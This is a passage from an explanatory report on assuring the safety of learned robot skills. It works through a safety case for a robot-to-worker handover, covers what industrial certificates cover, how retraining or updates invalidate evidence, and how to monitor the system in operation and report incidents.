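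AMLAS covers only the learned component, while *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, from the professional network Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), also covers the system around it. It sets objectives at three levels: the computation, where engineers mostly try to prevent faults; the surrounding architecture, which has to tolerate faults; and the complete platform, where engineers decide what the machine should do. The architecture level includes a separate group of objectives for adaptation. The document is most useful as a checklist for finding gaps. It has no equivalent of performance levels, and as of 2020 nobody had applied it to an entire autonomous system.

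### A safety case for the handover

The top claim could be that version 4 of the handover skill exposes workers at the bench to no more than the tolerable risk within the stated operating conditions. The conditions might allow only smooth parts under half a kilogram from an approved list, one trained worker at a time, two types of glove and a measured range of lighting.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
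|---|---|---|---|
| Certified guard | The arm keeps to its speed and force limits, and contact within them causes no injury | PL d certificates, the PFHD of each complete safety function, contact forces measured at the bench | The integrator measured only the contacts that someone had thought of |
| Skill contract | The gripper stays closed until the worker pulls, and the arm ends at a standstill | Reviewed code outside the network that blocks early opening, 4,100 test handovers without a violation | A part caught on a sleeve can produce the same pull as a hand |
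| Transitions | Every handover starts in a state that the contract permits | A model checker's report on the planner, sensor checks of the grip, tests from a random sample of real starting states | A camera has to detect whether a hand is between the jaws |

The figure of 4,100 trials accounts for the chance of error adding up across the three branches. If each branch relies on a statistical test with 95% confidence, the chance that all three results are right could be as low as 85%. To keep 95% confidence overall, each test needs about 98.3%, which changes the 3/n rule to 4.1/n. A bound of one violation in 1,000 handovers therefore takes 4,100 trials per test instead of 3,000.

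The case can tolerate a violation every three shifts or so only because the guard and the operating conditions limit the harm. If the camera misses a finger, the certified force limit keeps the squeeze below the injury threshold. If the gripper opens too early, the falling part does little harm because it is light and smooth.

Sharp brackets can cut a person even within the force limits, so the camera and the policy alone would have to prevent injury, and 4,100 trials are far too few to show that they can. The integrator should exclude brackets from the handover and have the arm put them on a tray. The safety argument is then most vulnerable to a mistake by whoever fills the bin, because a single bracket among the plastic caps invalidates the top claim even though every certificate remains valid. A fixed gauge or a separate loading station would probably improve safety more than another thousand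 test handovers.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate can apply to a component, a machine or one application. The robot arm maker Agile Robots has published a component certificate from TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, for embedded software called "Safety Core for Robot Applications", along with a companion certificate. The functions listed in the first include limits on speed, torque, power and force, the emergency stop, and configurable inputs and outputs. The second lists the safety level as category 3, PL d and SIL 2. Both refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, and the testing was voluntary.

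No skill appears in the list. The certificate supports the claim that the arm will keep to a force limit, but the integrator chooses the limit, the gripper, the parts and the position of the bin. The integrator also decides which scanner to connect to the configurable inputs and where to mount it. Even a perfectly reliable stop won't protect people who approach from a side the scanner doesn't cover. ISO 10218-2 therefore requires an assessment of the whole cell, even when every component has a certificate.

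Certifiers can also inspect a finished cell, and TÜV Rheinland offers such inspections for individual installations. It is also a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL), which means that the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, accepts it for product testing. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* announces an NRTL approval for its humanoid Digit in one customer's production line. That approval doesn't automatically extend to another factory. It also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone assessed the walking policy, since TÜV Rheinland describes its own NRTL mark as evidence of electrical and fire safety.

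### What had been certified by late 2026

Most certificates cover conventional safety equipment. Rocking Robots' *Safety certification for fenceless high speed industrial robot* reports that the MR-1, a fast arm for use without fences, has by its manufacturer's count 47 embedded safety functions at PL d, compared with 17 in common industrial robots. New sensors are also being certified, including the 3D ultrasonic sensor in Begg's (2026) *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*.

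AI has entered safety functions through perception. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a SIL 1 certificate for an AI camera sensor that stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone. The sensor is a counterexample to a white paper by Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, which maintains that technical and legal obstacles keep AI out of safety-critical settings. But SIL 1 is the lowest integrity level, below the PL d that most robot arms need, and detecting a person in a zone is much simpler than judging where a worker's fingers are during a handover.

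The humanoid robot Digit shows how manufacturers keep learned motion separate from certified safety. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a learned model that controls the robot's whole body. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety functions run on a separate safety controller that meets PL d and triggers a category 1 stop. If the learned model also balances the robot while it brakes, the certified controller relies on an uncertified policy to complete the stop.

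In June 2026, NVIDIA announced that it and Agility would check Digit's safety software and AI components against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469 "before final third-party certification". The AI helps detect people, so this case too concerns perception. In September, Agility presented a new humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026).

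China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) lists a functional safety certificate for another humanoid, the AGIBOT A3 Ultra, but doesn't name the functions, so the certificate might cover only an emergency stop. 财联社's *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证 生产设施投产时间有望提前30%* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Accenture are using NVIDIA technology to speed up certification, which might let factories start production 30% sooner. Their work would shorten the process but wouldn't provide a method for certifying a learned policy.

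No published certificate appears to cover a learned grasping, handover or walking skill as a safety function. Manufacturers don't have to publish their certificates, so one may exist, but that would be surprising because Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes safety standards for humanoids as still under development in December 2026. Projected shipments of humanoids for that year exceeded 50,000.

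### Which evidence survives a change?

Zheng and colleagues recommend treating contracts as versioned documents that change along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. If every piece of evidence also records the versions it applies to, engineers can work out what a change invalidates:

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained handover policy | Guard certificates, contact measurements at the same limits, the contract's text, the code that blocks early opening | Tests and proofs of the policy, alarm thresholds, the states in which the skill ends, how often it triggers the guard |
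| New skill, "place on tray", with its own weights | Guard certificates, tests of the old skills from the same starting states | Risk assessment and tests of the new skill, its transitions, the planner's choices |
| New part | Guard certificates, results for the old parts | Risk assessment, contact pressures, stopping distance if the part is heavier, tests of every skill that touches it |
| Update to a model that all the skills share | Guard certificates, the contracts' text, test plans | Tests and proofs of every skill, all transitions |

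The first row assumes that the guard meets the conditions for replacing a policy behind it. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat stage 6 each time they update the component. After retraining, they must also repeat stage 5, because its results apply only to the old weights.

Adding a skill also adds possible transitions between it and the existing skills. Going from four skills to five, for example, raises the number of ordered pairs from 12 to 20, so engineers have to examine up to eight new transitions or forbid some of them. The planner may also start the old skills in different situations once it has another option.

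An update to a shared model requires the most retesting because it can alter every skill. Each working cycle uses all four skills, so 3,000 cycles can test them together, but this takes more than nine shifts on one bench. With monthly updates, the tests would occupy that bench for about half its working time. Ten identical benches could finish the tests in one shift. An integrator without that capacity should stay on one model version and refuse automatic updates.

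Old recordings can sometimes replace new trials. Hawkins and colleagues mention shadow deployment, in which a new system runs on live data while an established one stays in control. Suppose a policy makes no random choices, and its new version computes exactly the same commands as the old one in all but a share q of handovers. The two versions then behave identically in the rest, so:

P(failure, new) ≤ P(failure, old) + q

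If engineers replay a year's 70,400 handovers and find no difference, they can be 95% confident that q is below 1 in 23,500. This could work when they move a network to a new computer or add a skill in separate weights. Ordinary retraining changes almost every command slightly, and small differences can grow as the arm moves, so they can't carry over the old results this way.

### Monitoring and incident reports

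The safety case also depends on assumptions that can become false even without an update. Hawkins and colleagues require the system to monitor these assumptions during operation and respond when one fails. In their example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight returns control to the driver when the light fades. The bench could similarly block a handover when its light sensor reads outside the tested range.

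How often the guard stops the arm is a useful warning because it changes long before anyone gets hurt. If the guard normally stops the arm once a shift and the stops are independent, the probability of five or more in a shift is about 0.4%. An alarm set at five stops would go off falsely less than once a year. A real alarm could be caused by new gloves, a shifted camera or a different batch of parts.

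After an incident, investigators need the model version, along with the camera images, planner's instruction, commands and force readings from the seconds before it. Without these records, they can't tell whether the planner started the handover wrongly or the skill violated its contract. An integrator can require the records by legal agreement before the planned EU rules take effect.

Reports should also go to the model's developer and the developer's other customers, because every robot with the same weights has the same fault. A failure that occurs once in 23,500 handovers would occur about every 73 shifts at one bench. Across 100 benches, it would occur more than once a shift, and the developer could warn all the sites before it had happened at most of them.
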